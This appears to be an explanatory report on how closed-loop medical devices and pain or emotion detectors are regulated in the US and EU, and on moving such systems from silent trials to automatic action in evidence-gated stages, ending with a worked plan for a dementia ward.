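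A manufacturer following the standard specifies how the whole system should respond to a change. Suppose a pump has a target index of 60 and a surgeon's cut lowers the index to 40. The pump gives more drug, and the index rises to 72, an overshoot of 12 points. It then settles at 63, with a settling time of six minutes and a steady-state deviation of 3 points. The manufacturer must decide which values are acceptable and test whether the pump achieves them under foreseeable disturbances.

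Other clauses cover fallback modes, alarms, usability, instructions and the recording of the system's variables. The FDA also suggests logging every clinician intervention, which would show, for example, how often anaesthetists had interrupted the automatic mode.

All these figures describe how well the controller controls its measured variable, so compliance with the standard can't replace clinical evidence about the signal. The 60601 standards also don't cover the implanted parts of devices such as brain stimulators, which have separate standards.

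### When software that only advises is a device

A company might hope to avoid device regulation by having its software advise a clinician instead of acting. In 2016 the US Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation, which replaced a 2022 version in January. To qualify for the exclusion, software must meet all four of these conditions:

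- It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a device that acquires signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

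Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out the condition about signals, which most pain detectors fail. Software that infers pain from a pulse sensor or an EEG headset is therefore a medical device, even if it only advises a nurse. Software that searched nurses' notes for signs of untreated pain could avoid being classed as a device if it showed which sentences it relied on. If it reported only "83% likely to be in pain", the nurse could not check its reasoning.

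Some critics argued that the FDA's 2022 guidance was too strict, adding conditions that Congress had not written and holding back innovation, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). But the requirement for reviewable reasons comes from the statute, and it makes sense given how readily clinicians follow wrong advice. A clinician with seconds to act can't review much, and JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* lists time-critical use among the features that can bring software under FDA oversight.

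The exclusion does not cover software for patients and caregivers. Such software is a device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, so companies have considerable control over whether their products count as devices. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* reports that the FDA has kept its policy of not regulating low-risk wellness products. A company can therefore sell a stress tracker for relaxation without FDA review, but selling the same software to detect depression would probably make it a device.

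### Europe's highest risk class

European law sets stricter rules for medical devices that act by themselves. The European Commission describes four classes of device: I (low risk), IIa, IIb and III (high risk). Rule 22 in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) puts a therapeutic device in class III if it has a built-in diagnostic function that significantly determines how the device manages the patient. The rule gives closed-loop systems and automated defibrillators as examples.

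A monitor that only displays a nociception index would normally be in class IIa or IIb. If a company connected it to a pump that used the index to set the dose, the combined system would be in class III. An outside organisation, called a notified body, must then assess it, and the manufacturer will usually have to run a clinical investigation.

The United States has no general rule like Europe's Rule 22, which puts closed-loop insulin systems in the top class. By contrast, in 2019 the FDA created a Class II category for software that adjusts insulin doses automatically.

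The European approach accounts for the loss of a nurse's check when a machine acts automatically. Its weakness is that a device's class does not depend on how much harm the device can do. A pump limited to tiny steps is in the same class as one that can give a large dose at once, so adding limits does not give the manufacturer an easier route to market, although the limits will help the pump pass the assessment.

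The rule may also change. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) would amend the annex containing the classification rules, so a company planning a product for 2028 should check the rules again.

### What the AI Act counts as an emotion

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an emotion recognition system as AI that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data comes from technical processing of physical or behavioural characteristics, such as a face or voice. The Act's explanatory *Recital 18*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, gives happiness, sadness, anger and shame as examples of emotions. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, including the fatigue of professional pilots and drivers.

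This distinction between pain and emotion fits poorly with the science. The IASP defines pain as partly emotional, and lowered brows count towards both the facial pain score and Ekman's angry face. Two companies could therefore train similar software on similar faces, and only the one that labelled its output "distress" would clearly be selling emotion recognition. Recitals guide interpretation but cannot override the Act's articles, so a company that relied on the label "pain" for software that reports fear or misery would be taking a risk.

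Written text is also outside the definition of emotion recognition, because the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) do not treat the content of what someone writes as biometric data. Software that infers suicidal intent from a written confession is therefore not emotion recognition. The guidelines do treat the way someone types as biometric data, so software that infers irritation from typing rhythm is emotion recognition.

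### The ban at work and in education

Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* gives the wording. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Lawmakers gave two reasons for the ban. Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025) quotes a recital in the Act that cites "limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability", three of the tests that Barrett and colleagues applied to facial expressions. The recital, which the German consultancy DATUREX reproduces, also cites the imbalance of power at work and in education. More accurate software could address the concern about reliability, but employees still could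 not freely refuse it.

According to the European Commission, employers can't use the therapeutic and safety exception to justify general stress monitoring or systems that look for burnout or depression. Therapeutic use requires an approved medical device, and safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft. A camera that detects a lorry driver's drowsiness doesn't need the exception, because fatigue is not an emotion under the Act.

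A European school may not use a camera to look for sad pupils, but on the Commission's reading it may use software to scan their essays for despair, subject to data protection law, even though the essays could reveal much more. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* describes the ban as narrower than the Act's definition of emotion recognition. But Article 5's ban on inferring emotions does not mention biometric data, and only the courts can settle whether it covers text.

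### High-risk duties and human oversight

Emotion recognition elsewhere, such as in a shop or a care home, is generally legal but high-risk. If a medical device needs outside assessment, AI that is the device itself or part of its safety functions is also high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, and show adequate accuracy and security.

They must also design for human oversight. Article 14 of the current Act, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires that a supervisor be able to understand the system's limits, resist automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. The law doesn't require anyone to approve each action, so an opioid pump could comply while acting alone if an anaesthetist could follow what it was doing and switch it off. The Act also requires the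 hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but sets no minimum share of errors they must catch.

If a system keeps learning after sale, its provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will shape its later behaviour. This requirement addresses problems like the opioid log that recorded needless doses as successes.

These duties may not apply to the Lille controller. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and a recital excludes software that only executes rules written by people. A list of if-then dosing rules may therefore fall outside the Act, though it would still be in class III under device law. The boundary is unclear because the European Union's 2026 amendment includes expert systems, which also follow rules, among the types of AI that assessors may handle.

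### The dates set in 2026

That amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect in July 2026 and postponed most of the high-risk duties because standards and national authorities were not ready. The main dates are now:

| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people when an emotion recognition system is being used on them |
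| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in medical devices |

Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that the European Parliament had proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most of its duties would not apply directly. Device makers had hoped for this change as well as a delay, but negotiators rejected it in the final compromise, and the adopted regulation moves only machinery. A manufacturer of an AI-controlled pump must therefore satisfy both the medical device rules and the AI Act.

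The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which AI Act duties it will limit because medical device law already gives equal or better protection. The proposed revision of the device rules could go further and make those rules the main framework.

Products sold before the deadlines get a generous exemption. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a pump in July 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption creates a poor incentive if the detector's accuracy is drifting, because a company that significantly changes the design to fix it loses the exemption.

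The amendment also makes it easier to test for unfair errors. In exceptional cases, providers may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias if other data isn't enough. They must protect the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. A company could use this exception to check whether its pain detector misses more cases in one ethnic group than in others.

### When a score is already a decision

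The amendment leaves the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's main privacy law, largely unaffected. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

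In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. A woman in Germany had been refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied information about her to the lender. SCHUFA told her the score but would not fully explain how it had calculated it, and argued that the lender made the decision. Under SCHUFA's argument, the borrower might get no explanation from anyone, because the agency would have made no decision and the lender did not know how the score worked.

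The same gap could arise between a company that scores distress and a school that buys the scores. If the school called a pupil's parents after 97 of every 100 high scores, the company could hardly argue that it only supplied information. It might need its own legal ground for making an automated decision, and might have to explain its method to the family. But the judgment concerned credit, so it is less certain that it applies to schools and hospitals.

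Human review can take a system outside Article 22, but only if the reviewers make the decision themselves. The careful reviewers in the earlier example, who reject four flags in five, clearly do. If reviewers approve nearly every flag, the software's score determines the outcome. The ruling doesn't set a percentage at which a score becomes decisive, which is another reason to record how often reviewers disagree with the software.

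Article 22 of the GDPR sets stricter rules for health data, which a solely automated decision may use only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Elsewhere, the GDPR lets organisations process health data to protect the life of someone who can't consent, but Article 22 does not list that ground. A chatbot company that wants software to alert relatives without human review should therefore get users' explicit consent in advance, for example through an opt-in feature.

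A hospital could similarly ask for consent to an automatic opioid pump before surgery. After the SCHUFA ruling, it would be unwise for the hospital to rely only on the argument that the anaesthetist made the decision by switching on the automatic mode. The wording of Article 22 may change, because the Commission proposed revising it in November 2025.

### Three products under the same rules

The examples in the table are a pump that doses an anaesthetised patient according to a nociception index, a consumer chatbot whose software flags suicidal messages for review, and an office camera that scores employees' stress.

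| | Opioid pump | Text-based distress detector | Workplace stress camera |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FDA closed-loop guidance | Applies if nociception counts as a physiologic variable | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| US device law | A device | A device only if the maker intends a medical purpose | Usually exempt if low-risk and sold for wellness |
| EU device law | Class III | Applies only with a medical purpose | Applies only with a medical purpose |
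| Emotion recognition under the AI Act | No | No, because text content is not biometric | Yes |
| Main effect of the AI Act | High-risk duties from August 2028, unless the controller only follows written rules | No high-risk duties in most cases | Banned since February 2025 |
| GDPR Article 22 | Explicit consent advisable | Depends on whether reviewers really decide | Could apply to decisions based on the score, if the camera were legal |
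| Largest gap | No direct measurement to check the index against | No required accuracy test before launch | No equivalent federal ban in the United States |

The text-based detector could reach the most people but faces the fewest checks before launch. The EU's AI Act would treat it as high-risk if it dispatched emergency services itself. Sending a message to a friend does not fall under that rule, even though a false alarm could do lasting harm to the user.

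Some American states have started to regulate this area. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for conversations about suicide that includes referring users to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they made. The law requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts but sets no minimum sensitivity, and the number of referrals doesn't show how many users in danger the software missed.

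## Move from silent testing to automatic action in stages

The FDA's guidance leaves the design of clinical studies open, so each manufacturer has to decide how much testing to do before its machine acts alone. The safest approach is to give the machine control gradually. Before each stage, the team should write down which results would advance the system to the next stage and which would return it to an earlier one, because after months of work the team will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

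| Stage | What the system does | What permits the next stage | What sends it back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silent running | Records estimates that treating staff can't see | Accuracy against an independent reference, on site and in each group | Poor accuracy or many missing readings |
| Alerts | Tells a human | Humans respond in time, and people fare better than without alerts | Ignored alerts or a rising share of false flags |
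| Recommendations | Proposes an action for a human to approve | The action helps, and the refused proposals include no dangerous ones | A dangerous proposal, or approvals without checking |
| Automatic action within tight limits | Takes small, reversible steps with a human nearby | Better outcomes than alerts, and enough uses without serious harm | Serious harm, or no advantage over alerts |
| Wider action | Acts more often, more strongly or with less supervision | Each further extension needs its own evidence | Drift or a new kind of incident |

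### What a silent trial can find

In a silent trial, software runs on real patients as they arrive, but the staff treating them can't see its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a Toronto team's test of software that used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which would need surgery. On images held back from the original dataset, the software had an AUC of 0.90, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the silent trial, its AUC was 0.50 and it flagged all 523 kidneys.

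The team first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the original data and had a different mix of left and right kidneys. Adjusting for both barely helped. The main cause was that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the score rose to about 0.85. They then retrained the software and ran a second silent trial, in which it scored 0.91. If the hospital had started with alerts, the software would have flagged every infant.

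A pain camera could fail after a hospital changes its lighting or video software. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, argue for testing AI locally, where such faults show up. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends locking the model before a silent trial. It also recommends recording missing data, delays and how often the model can't support a patient.

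Hiding the output raises an ethical problem, because staff might have acted on it. *Transforming sepsis management* notes that silent testing complicates informed consent for this reason. A team can keep the trial short and let one independent clinician see the output and warn staff if someone seems to be in danger. For software that detects suicidal messages, this may be the only acceptable kind of silent trial.

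### Why passing one stage does not settle the next

A silent trial can't show how nurses will respond to alerts. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) wrote *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, known as DECIDE-AI, for the first small studies in which software affects real care. They compare these studies to phase 1 and 2 drug trials, which come before the large trials that test whether a treatment works. The guideline treats staff as participants, so researchers should study how staff use the system and why they depart from its advice. A team can still improve the system at this stage, but should settle the design before a large trial.

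DECIDE-AI is for software that supports human decisions, and good results with alerts don't show what would happen if the machine acted. Suppose nurses respond to alerts for 100 patients by giving 30 a painkiller, turning 40 over, taking 20 to the toilet and leaving 10 alone, and most of the patients are comfortable an hour later. An automatic pump would have given all 100 the painkiller, and the alert data can't show how the 70 who didn't get it from the nurses would have responded.

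When a machine recommends specific actions, the person approving them removes many of the worst ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommended doses are dangerous and nurses refuse 45 of those. Patients receive 955 doses, of which five, or about 0.5%, are dangerous. If the machine acted alone, 5% would be dangerous. The team therefore has to ask independent clinicians which of the refused recommendations would have caused harm. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* similarly advises recording how clinicians override software without waiting for its accuracy to be established.

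Tight limits can also hide faults. If a pump can give only tiny doses, its mistakes may do too little harm for anyone to notice until someone raises the limit.

### Utah's gates for automatic prescriptions

Utah is letting two companies, Legion and Doctronic, test AI that renews existing prescriptions, and it has published numerical thresholds for moving from one stage to the next. Legion's AI must pass patients to a human if it detects suicidality or signs of mania, but neither company's AI infers pain or mood from a sensor. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a doctor must review each of Legion's first 250 requests before the prescription goes out, and doctors must agree with the AI more than 98% of the time. For the next 1,000 requests, doctors review after the prescription goes out and must agree more than 99% of the time.

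Doctronic's agreement rate depends on how agreement is defined. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the first doctor to review a case agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. After a second doctor reviewed the disputed cases, at least one doctor had approved 97% of the renewals. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the company has publicly cited 97% agreement. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they relied on information the AI had gathered, so they could have missed anything it didn't ask about.

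Neither figure would pass Legion's first gate. A team should decide before the first case who judges agreement and how to count disputes.

Doctors also judged that the AI had been overly cautious in 31% of the cases it escalated to them, and Doctronic said it could tune the system to approve more. That may be reasonable, but the results so far come from the more cautious version, so the count should restart after such a change.

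Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months of Doctronic's pilot, but also no robust evidence of benefit, because most outcome measures belong to later phases. Two of Utah's rules are worth copying. Doctronic's reviews start again for each group of medicines, and Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* says companies should publish their current phase and the date of each change.

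### Comparing automatic action with alerts

Before a machine acts widely by itself, researchers should compare automatic action with alerts in a randomised trial. Both groups should use the same sensor, software and threshold, so that they differ only in whether a flag leads to an action or an alert, unlike the groups in the Lille trial, which also had different dosing rules. A third group with neither alerts nor automatic action is also useful, since automatic action might do better than alerts only because alerts wear nurses out.

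The trial should measure, in order of importance:

- How people fare. They should report their own pain or distress if they can. Otherwise, raters who don't know which group a person is in should assess them at random times.
- Serious harm, such as slowed breathing or falls, including harm from too little treatment.
- The time from the start of the problem to relief, and the total amount of treatment.
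- The effect on staff, including how often they intervene and whether they can take over when the system fails.
- The detector's accuracy, which helps to explain the other results.

*AI as an intervention* also puts patient outcomes and safety first, and argues that researchers should justify any other measure by showing how it relates to the main outcome. A less accurate detector can do more good than a more accurate one if it acts sooner or more gently.

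*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) presents CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the standard reporting checklist for randomised trials and covers closed-loop systems that adjust drug infusions. Under this guideline, researchers should state the software version, how they handled poor signals, how outputs led to actions and what errors they found. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI* checked 65 trials and found that they typically met 90% of the guideline but often left out the software version. Without the version number, a hospital can't tell whether it is buying the product the researchers tested.

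### How many uses it takes to show safety

A trial large enough to show a benefit can be far too small to show safety, because serious harm is usually rare. If p is the probability of a serious event in one use, the chance of seeing none in n independent uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, so this is the upper 95% limit on the rate when no events have been seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons who have had no complications in more than 30 patients. The table gives the exact figure for 26 uses.

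| Uses without a serious event | Highest rate still plausible |
| --- | --- |
| 26 (the automatic cases in Lille) | 11% |
| 250 (Legion's first gate) | 1.2% |
| 1,250 (both of Legion's gates) | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against using the rule to compare treatments. If nothing goes wrong in 26 automatic cases and 3,000 manual ones, the limits are 11% and 0.1%, but the difference does not show that automatic treatment is more dangerous. One serious event raises the limit to about 4.7 ÷ n, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 would then take about 4,700 uses.

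The uses also have to be independent. Suppose a pump gives 3,000 doses to 30 patients, and one person in 50 has a condition that makes the drug dangerous. There is a 55% chance that none of the 30 has it, however many doses they receive.

Checking groups separately takes far more data. If 5% of the 3,000 uses involve patients with kidney failure, the limit for that group is 3 ÷ 150, or 2%. Lowering it to 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 uses in that group, or 60,000 overall if the hospital enrolled patients as they arrived. Recruiting more patients with kidney failure would be quicker.

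Small groups also make accuracy figures unreliable. In the second Toronto trial, the software caught all six obstructed kidneys in girls, but with so few cases, its true sensitivity for girls could be as low as 54%. Kwong and colleagues give a confidence interval of 100% to 100%, which is far too narrow for six cases.

### Monitoring when treatment hides the answer

Once a system treats someone, nobody can see what would have happened without the treatment. The log can therefore record needless treatments as successes, as with the automatic opioid pump described earlier.

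The most direct solution is to withhold some actions at random. On one flag in 20, for example, the system could alert a nurse instead of acting, and the nurse would assess the patient before doing anything else. If nurses find pain in 70 of 100 assessments one month but only 50 of 100 in a later month, the detector has probably got worse. The team can also compare outcomes. If 75% of patients are comfortable half an hour after an automatic action and 74% are comfortable half an hour after an alert, the team may as well go back to alerts.

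Withholding an action is ethical when an alert is a reasonable substitute and the patient, or someone who can decide for them, has agreed. For example, it would be wrong for a car not to brake when its driver is unconscious. When an action can't wait, a team can compare cases just above the threshold with cases just below it, since the two groups should be similar except that the system acted only on the cases above.

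*AI as an intervention* also recommends off-policy evaluation, which uses past records to estimate how a different decision rule would have performed. This works only if the records include similar people who received different actions, so it can't rely on records from a machine that acts on every flag. Randomly withholding some actions provides the necessary variation.

Withholding actions reveals false flags but not missed cases. To find missed cases, staff need to keep asking people at random times how they feel. A rising override rate may mean the software has got worse, and a falling rate may mean staff have stopped checking. Engineers can often catch drift early by tracking image formats, missing readings and the number of flags per person. Staff also need a way to report incidents that doesn't rely on the system's log, because a machine that failed to detect an overdose won't have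 recorded it.

There is little evidence on how well such monitoring works. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) found only 18 empirical studies of clinical AI after development, few of which monitored systems in live use. It concluded that monitoring was more useful when tied to a way of correcting problems. A hospital should therefore name someone who can switch off the automatic mode, and it should set the thresholds at which that person must do so.

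### A plan for a dementia ward

Suppose a company has built a system for patients with dementia. Once an hour, it uses a camera and mattress sensors to estimate whether a patient is in at least moderate pain. The company wants the mattress to tilt a few degrees when the system detects pain, to take weight off a sore hip. Eventually it would like the system to give painkillers too. The figures in this plan are invented.

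The hospitals first need a reference to test the system against. At random times, two trained nurses who can't see the system's output each score the patient on an observation scale, and a third settles disagreements. If the patient can still answer a simple question about pain, that answer overrides the scores. For patients who can't answer, the test measures only how well the system agrees with the nurses.

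| Stage | Gate | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silent: 60 patients, 1,000 checks | Sensitivity of at least 75% overall and 70% in each group; at least 60% of flags correct | 80% overall, but 50% in patients with Parkinson's disease; 71% of flags correct |
| Alerts: two wards, three months | Nurses answer 80% within 15 minutes and find pain at 60% of alerts; pain at random checks falls by 3 percentage points more than on similar wards | Nurses answer 85% in time and find pain at 66%; pain falls from 20% of checks to 16%, with no change elsewhere |
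| Recommended tilts: ten wards, 300 patients | 3,000 recommendations with no serious injury and no refused tilt that would have caused one | Fails, then passes after a redesign |
| Automatic tilts: 20 wards, half with alerts only | Pain at random checks at least 3 points lower than with alerts; no increase in falls | 12% of checks against 16%; no increase in falls |
| Wider use | 30,000 automatic tilts without a serious injury | Still counting |

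In the silent trial, patients are in pain at 200 of the 1,000 checks. The system detects 160 of these and raises 64 false flags. But 20 of the 200 involve patients with Parkinson's disease, which can make the face rigid, and the system detects only 10 of those. The hospitals exclude patients with Parkinson's from later stages until the company passes a new silent trial with at least 100 checks at which people with the disease are in pain.

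During the alert stage, the system returns to silent testing if nurses find pain after fewer than half of the alerts in any two-week period.

At the next stage, a nurse at the bedside approves or refuses each tilt. Nurses refuse 240 of the first 3,000. Independent clinicians review the refusals and conclude that two of the tilts would have caused serious injury, both in patients who had recently fallen and had an undiagnosed hip fracture. With two events in 3,000, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.1 in 1,000, so the system fails this stage. The company adds a rule that blocks tilting after a fall until a clinician has examined the patient. The count restarts, and none of the next 3,000 recommended tilts is judged likely to cause serious injury.

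The mattress can then tilt by itself, but by no more than 5 degrees, no more than five times a day on each ward, and only while a nurse is nearby. It stops if the patient resists or anyone presses a button on the bed. The hospitals randomly assign ten wards to automatic tilting and ten to alerts. About 1,200 independent checks per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 16% to 12% in the share of checks that find pain. Checks on the same ward tend to give similar results, so the hospitals plan for 4,800 per group. If the difference is only one percentage point, the mattress goes back to alerts even if every tilt was safe.

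Five tilts a day is about 1,800 a year, so one serious injury per 1,000 tilts would still mean almost two per ward each year. The hospitals therefore require 30,000 automatic tilts without a serious injury before they allow tilting at night or on more wards. With all 20 wards taking part, that takes about ten months. In the meantime, the system sends one flag in 20 to a nurse instead of tilting the mattress. If nurses find pain in fewer than half of these cases in any month, every ward returns to alerts. A serious injury stops automatic tilting everywhere until the hospitals find the cause.

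The system never goes beyond an alert for painkillers, and the hospitals write this into the plan from the start. Most of these patients can't say whether a drug has helped, and a heavily sedated patient can look comfortable, so the system could record an overdose as a success. Waiting for a nurse who arrives within 15 minutes also adds little delay, because a tablet takes longer than that to work. The hospitals would reconsider only if the company found a signal that matched pain reports from patients who can still speak, both before and after they took the drug.
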